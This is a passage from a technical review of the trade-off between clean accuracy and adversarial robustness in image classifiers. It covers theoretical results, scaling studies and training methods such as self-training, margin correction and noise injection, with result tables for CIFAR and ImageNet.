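Bahmani's result is a lower bound. For some simple distributions, researchers have calculated the whole trade-off. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. Class 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. The most accurate classifier predicts class 1 when

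$$x^\top\mu>\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If perturbations have Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\|\mu\|$, the most robust classifier has the same form, but its threshold is the original one divided by $1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|$. If the classes are equally common, both thresholds are zero and the most robust classifier loses no clean accuracy. If one class is rarer, the robust boundary moves towards it and clean accuracy falls. No classifier can then achieve both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

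Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the result with $\|\mu\|=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. For these values the formulas give the following accuracies:

| | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Most robust classifier | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% |

The most robust classifier loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy.

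Noise can produce the same loss. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs multiplies the best threshold by $1+\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ the threshold doubles, as it does for an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$, so noise training and adversarial training yield the same classifier. Some loss is unavoidable with these data, and the strength of the noise determines how much. In this case, the regularisation explanation and the data explanation describe the same effect.

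Larger losses can appear suddenly. Dobriban and colleagues show that with three Gaussian classes in a row, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class, and so get every example of it wrong. A slight change in the perturbation limit or the class proportions can be enough to cause this.

They also derive the best robust linear classifier when the limit applies to each feature separately. It subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the size of each feature's mean and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$. This is how Tsipras and colleagues' weak features disappear. In a data set whose features have many different strengths, raising the limit would remove them one by one, and clean accuracy would fall gradually.

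### Real classes lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real pictures are not like these distributions. In four image collections, they measured the distance between the closest two training pictures from different classes, defined as the largest difference in any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The collections include MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes of animals.

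| Collection | Usual limit ε | Closest pair from different classes | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 pictures in SVHN. Test pictures were at least as far from training pictures of other classes as training pictures of different classes were from each other.

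If classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of up to $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible example. Moving an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the assigned class stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and comes from current training methods. They add that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution lacks this separation, because Gaussian features can take any value and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

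The proof is sound, but the measurements support its premise only weakly. The classifier in the proof depends on every picture that could belong to each class, whereas the distances were measured only between pictures in a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect pictures closer than the limit to be rare.

Tsipras and colleagues' distribution shows that separation between classes in a sample can be misleading. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 900 weak features of mean 0.1, the closest two examples from different classes will typically still differ by about 3 in some feature, eight times the 0.4 needed for a limit of $\varepsilon=0.2$. By this measure, the sample looks better separated than CIFAR-10, because in high dimensions almost any two examples differ substantially in some feature. Yet for the same limit, the theorem rules out any classifier that is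 both highly accurate and robust on new examples. A test picture can also be as far from the training pictures of its own class as it is from every other class, even when that distance is large.

The separation argument applies even less to the salt-and-pepper experiment, because that noise can change a colour value by up to 1, far more than the distances in the table.

Yang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence for their view. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training pictures and about 93% of training pictures under attack, but only 83.5% of clean test pictures, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary network. Its combination of accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new pictures. Adding dropout raised clean test accuracy to 85.2%, so the data cannot have forced all of the loss. The high training accuracy is weaker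 evidence, because a large network could also memorise a well-separated sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution.

### A classifier may exist without training finding it

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the objection that robust and accurate classifiers exist. People seem to be an example, but on some benchmarks they are less accurate than networks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even where a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile features. Robust training stops networks from using those features, which lowers accuracy unless they learn equally predictive replacements. This weaker claim fits the separation measurements, but it means that the loss depends on networks and training as well as on data. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still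 cite both Tsipras and colleagues' theorem and fragile features as explanations of the trade-off.

Finding the better classifier may also require too much computation. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents an informal theorem that robust classifiers can exist and be learnable in principle even though no efficient statistical-query algorithm finds them. Such algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and gradient-based training largely does the same. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need many more parameters than are needed to fit the data, which would be another obstacle for networks of ordinary size.

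*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers, which learn a task from examples in their input. With unlimited data, adversarial training increases their clean error by a fixed amount for some Gaussian mixtures and not at all for others. As in Dobriban and colleagues' model, whether clean accuracy falls depends on the structure of the data.

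In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, for very flexible classifiers, the robust decision boundary lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the most accurate one, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. A small shift in the boundary affects few inputs in most data, so training against a weak enough adversary should reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

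Tsipras and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this view. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 against adversarial perturbations with Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$. With ordinary training, the network had 92.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this by 0.4 points at $\varepsilon=0.08$, 3.8 points at 0.31 and 16.5 points at 1.25. Even at $\varepsilon=0.08$, it raised robust accuracy against perturbations of that size from 46% to 85%.

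These results are compatible with the theorem about weak features, because one argument fixes the distribution and the other fixes $\varepsilon$. For any given distribution, a small enough $\varepsilon$ leaves the weak features usable. But if $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.2 while the same information is spread over more features, each feature's mean eventually falls below 0.2. With 100 weak features of mean 0.3, a classifier that averages them still gets 84% right under attack. With 900 of mean 0.1, its clean accuracy is the same, but almost every attack succeeds.

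## The view that more data and larger networks would remove the loss

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it because there are too few examples to identify it or too few weights to represent it. If so, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as training sets and networks grow.

### Correct examples that raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training examples with correct labels can make a model worse on clean inputs. They studied linear regression in which the true function is linear and robust and the labels contain no errors, so nothing in the data forces a trade-off. The model has more weights than there are examples, so many settings of the weights fit every example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

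Their smallest case has three inputs. The correct output is $x_1+x_3$, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. The least-norm fit has weights (0, 0, 1) and ignores $x_1$. Adding a perturbed version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1. The norm is then smallest when those two weights are equal, which gives (½, ½, 1). The model has learned half of the true dependence on $x_1$ and a false dependence on $x_2$.

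Whether the extra example helps depends on the variances of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the mean squared error on clean inputs is $\lambda_1$ without the extra example and $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$ with it. When $\lambda_1$ is 1, the extra example lowers the error from 1 to 0.5 if $\lambda_2$ is also 1, but raises it to 2.75 if $\lambda_2$ is 10.

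In general, take the difference between the true weights and the ordinary model's weights. Let $v$ be the part of it that the extra examples teach, $w$ the part that is still missing, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the inputs. Adding the examples reduces the clean error by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

Only the second term can be negative. With $\lambda_2=10$ the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. If all inputs have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and extra examples cannot increase the error. Enough data also removes the effect, because once the examples cover every direction, $w$ is zero and so is the second term.

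This mechanism differs from the sensitivity penalty. The extra example makes the model steeper overall, since the sum of its squared weights rises from 1 to 1.5. The model becomes insensitive only to the change from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). More data also has the opposite effect here from its effect in the earlier linear model with 50 features, where a fixed amount of noise did more harm with 20,000 examples than with 1,000.

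### Borrowing the ordinary model's answers

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training. Three groups, one of which included Raghunathan, had introduced the method in 2019 to improve robust accuracy. An ordinary model, trained on the labelled examples, first assigns labels to a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains robustly on both sets.

In the three-input example, the robust model must still fit both examples, so its first two weights add up to 1. Of the weights that satisfy this, training now selects those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. With $\lambda_2=10$, putting weight on $x_2$ changes those predictions a lot, so the model puts 10/11 on $x_1$ and 1/11 on $x_2$. Its clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this kind of regression, with unlimited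 unlabelled inputs, the self-trained model never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 500,000 unlabelled images and a wide residual network. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The TRADES method penalises clean and boundary errors separately.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
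|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training loses 7.9 points without the extra pictures. With them, it loses 4.6 points against an ordinary network trained on the same extra pictures. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the ordinary network in the first row, which gives a loss of 3.4 points. Self-training therefore removes about 40% of the loss, whereas in the linear theory it removes all of it.

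Against weaker adversaries, self-training more than recovered the lost accuracy. At limits of 1/255 and 2/255, adversarial training lowered a smaller network's clean accuracy by 0.5 and 1.9 points. Self-training raised it to 95.6% and 95.2%, above the ordinary network's 94.6%. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra pictures alone, which raised the larger ordinary network's accuracy by 1.2 points.

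Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, the smallest a fortieth of the full set. The clean-accuracy loss shrank as the training set grew. The networks correctly classified nearly all their training examples, clean and perturbed, so the loss did not come from underfitting. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes the same trend, as well as a simple curve-fitting problem in which self-training removed most of the loss. The researchers infer that the loss could disappear with unlimited data. That is a reasonable guess, but the loss could still level off above zero beyond 50,000 pictures.

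### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. They use two Gaussian classes with opposite means in $d$ dimensions. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and each feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label (1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the averages as weights.

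A single training example is enough for more than 99.9% clean accuracy. On a new input, the correct class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. But an adversary who may change every feature by 0.25 can lower that score by a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly random error and their absolute values sum to about 40,700. The adversary can therefore remove about 10,200 points, which leaves robust accuracy at about 47%. Averaging four examples halves the random error in the weights. The adversary can then remove only about 5,400 points, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

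If the standard deviation of the features grows as $d^{1/4}$, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but robustness requires on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm needs at least this many, up to a factor of $\log d$.

The theorem explains low robust accuracy on small data sets. Under attack, Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all of its training pictures but only 47% of test pictures, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. The theorem does not predict any loss of clean accuracy. In the example, extra data makes the same classifier both more accurate and more robust.

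The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. When every feature is either 1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10.

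### More data can first widen the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the difference in clean test loss between robust and ordinary models can grow as the training set grows. They also used two Gaussian classes, with a linear loss equal to the negative of the score for the correct class. They limited each weight to an absolute value of at most 1.

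One feature is enough to see the effect. Let its mean be 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 2. Training averages the feature times the label. The ordinary model sets its weight to 1 if this average is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The adversarially trained model does the same only if the average is more than $\varepsilon$ from zero, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For this example, the difference in average clean loss works out as follows:

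| Training examples | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With one example, both models are little better than guessing. With more data, the ordinary model soon learns the right sign, while the robust model's weight often stays at zero because the feature's sample average is not reliably above $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below the true mean of 1, the robust model also learns the right sign given enough data, and the gap closes. If $\varepsilon$ is above the mean, more data only makes the robust model more likely to ignore the feature. Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for many features when $\varepsilon$ is either below every feature's mean or above all of them.

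Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study the robust model's clean loss by itself. When the model is trained against a weak adversary, more data always lowers this loss. With a medium adversary, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as data is added. With a strong one, it keeps rising beyond some number of examples.

A linear loss is a poor measure of accuracy, so Min and colleagues also construct a problem where they can count errors. Points of one class lie at height $\mu$ and points of the other at $-\mu$, at positions 1 to $N$ along a line, and the boundary may have a different height at each position. Before seeing any data, the classifier puts the boundary at zero everywhere and makes no mistakes. If the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\mu$, protecting a training point pushes the boundary past the other class's point at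 the same position, so the classifier gets that point wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% towards 50% as the training set covers more positions, but the underlying cause is the conflict between the data and the perturbation limit.

For photographs and small perturbation limits, Raghunathan and colleagues' results on subsets of CIFAR-10 suggest that the full dataset is already past any stage where more data widens the accuracy gap. These models don't show how much data it would take to end that stage at a limit of 8/255.

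### Larger networks

A network also needs enough capacity to fit the perturbed examples. Raghunathan and colleagues' smaller network could fit them only at low perturbation limits, such as 2/255.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, compared two network sizes under a form of noise training. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two pictures, with their labels averaged in the same way. In the noisy version, the researchers replaced one of the pictures with pure random noise half of the time and gave it the label "none". They compared clean accuracy on CIFAR-100:

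| Network | Mixup | Noisy mixup | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.3% | 72.2% | 6.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 75.5% | 3.8 points |

The larger network lost 2.3 points less, which is more than the variation between repeated runs would easily explain. It also gained slightly more accuracy on corrupted pictures (2.1 points against 1.2), so it did not keep its clean accuracy by giving up robustness. But the comparison covers only two networks, and they differ in design as well as size. The extra "none" class also contributes to the loss. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost 1.6 points with noisy mixup, and 0.7 of those appeared when the researchers added the class without mixing noise into real pictures.

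The result fits the view that networks are too small, but it also fits the regularisation explanation, because the same penalty should reduce clean accuracy less in a network with more spare weights.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the best-known result on network size. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that causes it. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and labels whose random errors have variance $\nu^2$. If a network with $p$ weights has a mean squared training error of $\nu^2-\tau$ or less, then

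$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. About $n$ weights are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about $nd$.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a sphere in high dimensions have this property. Under this assumption, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

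The theorem also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large, and it fails for three-layer networks without that assumption. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the assumption for two-layer networks. If a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units fits the labels so closely that it also fits part of their random errors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Each hidden unit puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. A smooth function can therefore have only mild kinks, which limits how many distinct smooth functions the network can represent. As a result, fitting the labels smoothly takes roughly one hidden unit per example.

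Neither theorem implies that a small robust network must lose clean accuracy. They relate training error to the steepest slope, and they apply only to networks that fit some of the random errors in the training labels. Fitting those errors does not improve predictions on new inputs. For example, if the correct output is a gently sloping linear function, a linear model with $d$ weights can be both smooth and as accurate as possible, although fitting the label errors smoothly would take about $nd$ weights. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law.

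Later work leaves this open. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robustness on new inputs. It shows that a sufficiently smooth function that has fitted label errors must have a higher robust loss on new inputs than on its training set. This result compares one model's training and test performance and does not compare its clean accuracy with an ordinary model's. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) adds that without the isoperimetry assumption, about $n$ weights may be enough for a smooth fit.

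Bubeck and Sellke also speculate that robust ImageNet networks may need 10 to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had at the time. The estimate depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs really occupy, so I would not rely on it heavily.

### What scale has bought

Since 2020, researchers have enlarged training sets mostly by generating data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained on pictures from a diffusion model and reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 4.6 points above the previous best. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 8.0 points. They used no outside data sets, so the original pictures evidently contained information about robust classification that direct training on them had not extracted.

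Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far larger networks and more data can raise accuracy. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for larger runs. Their best network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. The TRADES network of 2020 had 84.0% clean accuracy and, under a somewhat easier attack with the same limit, 55.4% robust accuracy. Both rose together, which is strong evidence that limited resources caused much of the earlier loss.

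Some loss probably remains. The best robust network is 1.5 points below Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary network and about 6 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 100%. Neither comparison keeps both the architecture and the images the same. Further scaling seems to add little clean accuracy, since a network with only 79 million weights had already reached 93.1%.

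*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes Wang, Pang and colleagues' method as the state of the art, and builds on it with up to 50 million generated images. It also uses the diffusion model to guide the classifier's internal representations during training.

The fitted curves do not reach zero. For $N$ weights and $D$ generated pictures of perfect quality, Bartoldson and colleagues fit

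$$\text{test loss}=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

and find that $E$, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, is about 0.5. This test loss combines clean and adversarial performance, so the curves cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy would disappear. They do predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Clean accuracy must be at least as high as robust accuracy, so that plateau would allow any clean-accuracy loss from zero to about ten points.

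To find out why the plateau is below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify the rest correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed their original class, and some plainly showed a different one. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can spoil pictures in the same way. More data and more weights would not help with those pictures, because the network would still be trained to give the original label.

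## The view that training objectives cause the loss and can be changed

Several researchers argue that much of the clean-accuracy loss occurs because robust training trains networks to give unreasonable answers, such as the original label for a picture that no longer shows its original class. If they are right, a better objective should recover clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

### One label for a whole neighbourhood

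In 2022, Pang and colleagues argued that the usual definition of robustness demands too much smoothness. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of class 1 at input $x$, and $f$ the network's output. With squared error, adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x')-\eta(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

This objective rewards a constant output throughout the neighbourhood of $x$, even where the true probability changes. Suppose $\eta$ follows a wave between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is at least half a wavelength. A network that outputs $\eta$ has a loss of 0.69, while one that always outputs ½ has a loss of 0.125. Minimising the objective therefore favours the second network, which cannot tell the classes apart.

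Pang and colleagues' correction compares $f(x')$ with $\eta(x')$, so the exact function has zero loss for any $\varepsilon$. But the training set contains no label for $x'$. If the loss is a true distance, using $\eta(x)$ instead changes it by at most the distance between $\eta(x)$ and $\eta(x')$, which does not depend on the network. Pang and colleagues therefore trained with distance-based losses, which limit the harm from the wrong target but do not remove it.

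Noise injection has the same flaw, because a noisy copy of $x$ keeps the label of $x$. If each copy instead had the label appropriate to its new position, the best function would be $\eta$ itself, and the noise would only supply more training data. The wave $\sin(\omega x)$ shrinks under noise because the labels are copied. The objective explanation and the regularisation explanation therefore describe largely the same effect in the case of noise.

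Photographs of different classes mostly lie far apart compared with the usual limits on perturbation size, so the true label should rarely change within those limits. Bartoldson and colleagues counted spoiled pictures amounting to about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The share may be higher, because they counted only pictures that their network got wrong. The flaw could plausibly account for a few points of lost accuracy under adversarial training.

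### Margins wider than the limit

An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. To resist every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$, a classifier needs margins only slightly larger than $\varepsilon$. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in 2022 that adversarial training makes margins much larger than this in some adversarial directions.

Suppose one class always produces the input 0, the other is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. A boundary at 0.5 gives perfect clean and robust accuracy. Moving it to 1.2 widens the first class's margin but can't improve that class's robust accuracy, which is already perfect, and it misclassifies a fifth of the second class.

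Their remedy adds a helper picture for each training picture. If the attack changes $x$ to $x+r$, the helper is $x+2r$, with the label that an ordinary network gives to $x+r$. This label is often wrong for the original picture, and training on it makes the boundary less likely to move much further out than the attack reaches.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, list 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy for this method on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Their own run of standard adversarial training reached 56.6% and 25.0%. The figures come from separate experiments, but if they are comparable, the method gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

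Wang and colleagues focus on training pictures close to the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255 and picked out the pictures that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack a tenth as large. Weakening the attacks on these pictures barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures substantially lowered robust accuracy.

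Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations near the boundary. It also takes two random variations of each picture, attacks both, and blends the results. The network is trained so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked variations. This lets the output change gradually with the input, whereas standard adversarial training pushes the network towards one fixed answer.

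The robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Cons-AT is an earlier method that also attacks two variations of each picture.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
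| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

The improvement in robustness remains under strong attacks but is smaller. On CIFAR-10, the gain over standard adversarial training is 3.2 points against a 100-step gradient attack and 1.2 points against AutoAttack. Cons-AT is the better comparison for equal computation, and the advantage over it on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers also added their changes to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, which raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 93% clean accuracy, so a loss of roughly ten points remains.

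### Shared normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers subtract each activation's average over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation. At prediction time, they instead use running averages collected during training.

An activation can have different averages on clean and perturbed pictures. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 on both, and its average is 0 on clean pictures and 2 on perturbed ones. If the two kinds arrive in separate batches, the normalisation layer centres both on zero during training. But the running average it uses at prediction settles near 1. Clean activations are then centred near −1, so the later layers receive values with a different average from those they were trained on.

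In 2020, Xie and colleagues trained a network with two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all other weights. The network used only the clean-image layers to make predictions. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points and its accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points. Training on adversarial images therefore does not have to reduce clean accuracy.

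However, the network never trains on adversarial pictures using the normalisation layers that it uses for prediction, so the method does not ensure that the network will resist strong attacks. Constructing each batch of adversarial pictures also takes several extra passes through the network, so the method uses more computation than the ordinary training it is compared with.

### Diluting the noise

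A simple way to protect clean accuracy is to leave some training data clean. For this reason, Rusak and colleagues add Gaussian noise to only half the images in each batch. To second order, this halves the sensitivity penalty.

In 2019, Lopes and colleagues proposed Patch Gaussian, which adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ only inside a square patch at a random position in each picture. If a pixel falls inside the patch with probability $q$, the average second-order penalty on it is the same as for noise of variance $q\sigma^2$ over the whole picture. If the regularisation explanation is right, Patch Gaussian should therefore recover some clean accuracy.

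Diluting the training data with clean pictures weakens the penalty, and when the noise is strong it can also let the network treat clean and noisy pictures differently. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5 in L2 distance, and its grain is easy to detect, so a sufficiently flexible network could learn a separate function for each kind of picture without conflict. A network that trains only on noisy pictures has to extrapolate to clean ones.

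*Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports an independent test of Patch Gaussian, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 93.3% and raised accuracy on one set of noisy images from 13% to 78%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the method provided almost no robustness, raising accuracy on noisy images only from 3.7% to 3.9%. None of these tests used adversarial attacks.

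### Learning the noise level or changing its direction

Parametric noise injection (He et al., 2019) sets the amount of noise in each layer through training. The network adds Gaussian noise, scaled by a trainable coefficient, to its weights or activations. Training only on clean examples would usually drive this coefficient towards zero, because less noise means a smaller penalty. He et al. therefore also included adversarial examples in the loss, which can keep the coefficient above zero.

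Adding noise to adversarial training reportedly raised a ResNet-20's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 points and its accuracy under a gradient attack by 6.8 points. The noise stays on during prediction, so a gradient computed from one random draw may mislead the attacker. A strong attack has to average gradients over many draws, and the 6.8-point gain could shrink under such an attack.

In *A Novel Noise Injection-based Training Scheme for Better Model Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also train the noise levels together with the weights. They tested spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They report much better adversarial robustness and slightly better clean accuracy than with conventional gradient-based training. Both data sets are easy, so these results provide little evidence about the losses on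 harder pictures.

Jacobsen and colleagues project noise onto the tangent directions of the data's surface, but this noise can still push a point off the surface where it curves. They therefore tried two more versions. One moves each point along a shortest path on the surface, and the other moves it along the surface in small random steps.

In one experiment, a small network learned a function from 200 points on a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. At each method's best noise variance, ordinary Gaussian noise left the error unchanged, while projected noise reduced it to 62% of the error without noise, the shortest-path version to 47%, and the random walk to 46%. On a thin ring, all four kinds of noise raised the average error by 10 to 24%, although the uncertainty was about as large as these increases.

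These experiments measured how well networks predict numbers on known surfaces. The surface for photographs is unknown, so a method for them would first have to estimate it. The approach may also lose the desired robustness, because it does not penalise slopes in directions that point off the surface, and most random pixel noise lies in those directions.

### Alternating noisy and clean epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In their main experiments, Wiemann and colleagues add either Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise to every training picture in one epoch out of five and leave the pictures clean in the other four. Their formula would give one noisy epoch in six, but they count 20 in a run of 100.

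Switching suddenly to noisy pictures can make the gradient much larger, especially late in training, when the clean gradient is small. To keep a noisy epoch from undoing earlier progress, Wiemann and colleagues multiply each noisy gradient by

$$p=f\,\frac{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|g_{\text{noisy}}\|}$$

The numerator is the average length of the gradient over the last clean epoch, and the denominator is the length of the current noisy gradient. They set $f=0.4$, so a noisy step is 40% as long as a typical recent clean one. If all clean steps had the same length, the noisy epochs would contribute only about 9% of the total distance travelled in training. (This ignores the rescaling that some optimisers apply themselves.)

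They trained a wide residual network from scratch on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The corrupted test images have 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. All results are averages over five runs.

| Network and data | Noisy epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
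|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | None | 74.3% | 47.4% |
| | Gaussian | 75.1% | 52.5% |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 75.2% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 74.2% | 10.9% |
| | Gaussian | 74.5% | 11.8% |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 74.9% | 12.7% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | None | 79.9% | 30.5% |
| | Gaussian | 80.5% | 33.9% |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 80.0% | 32.3% |

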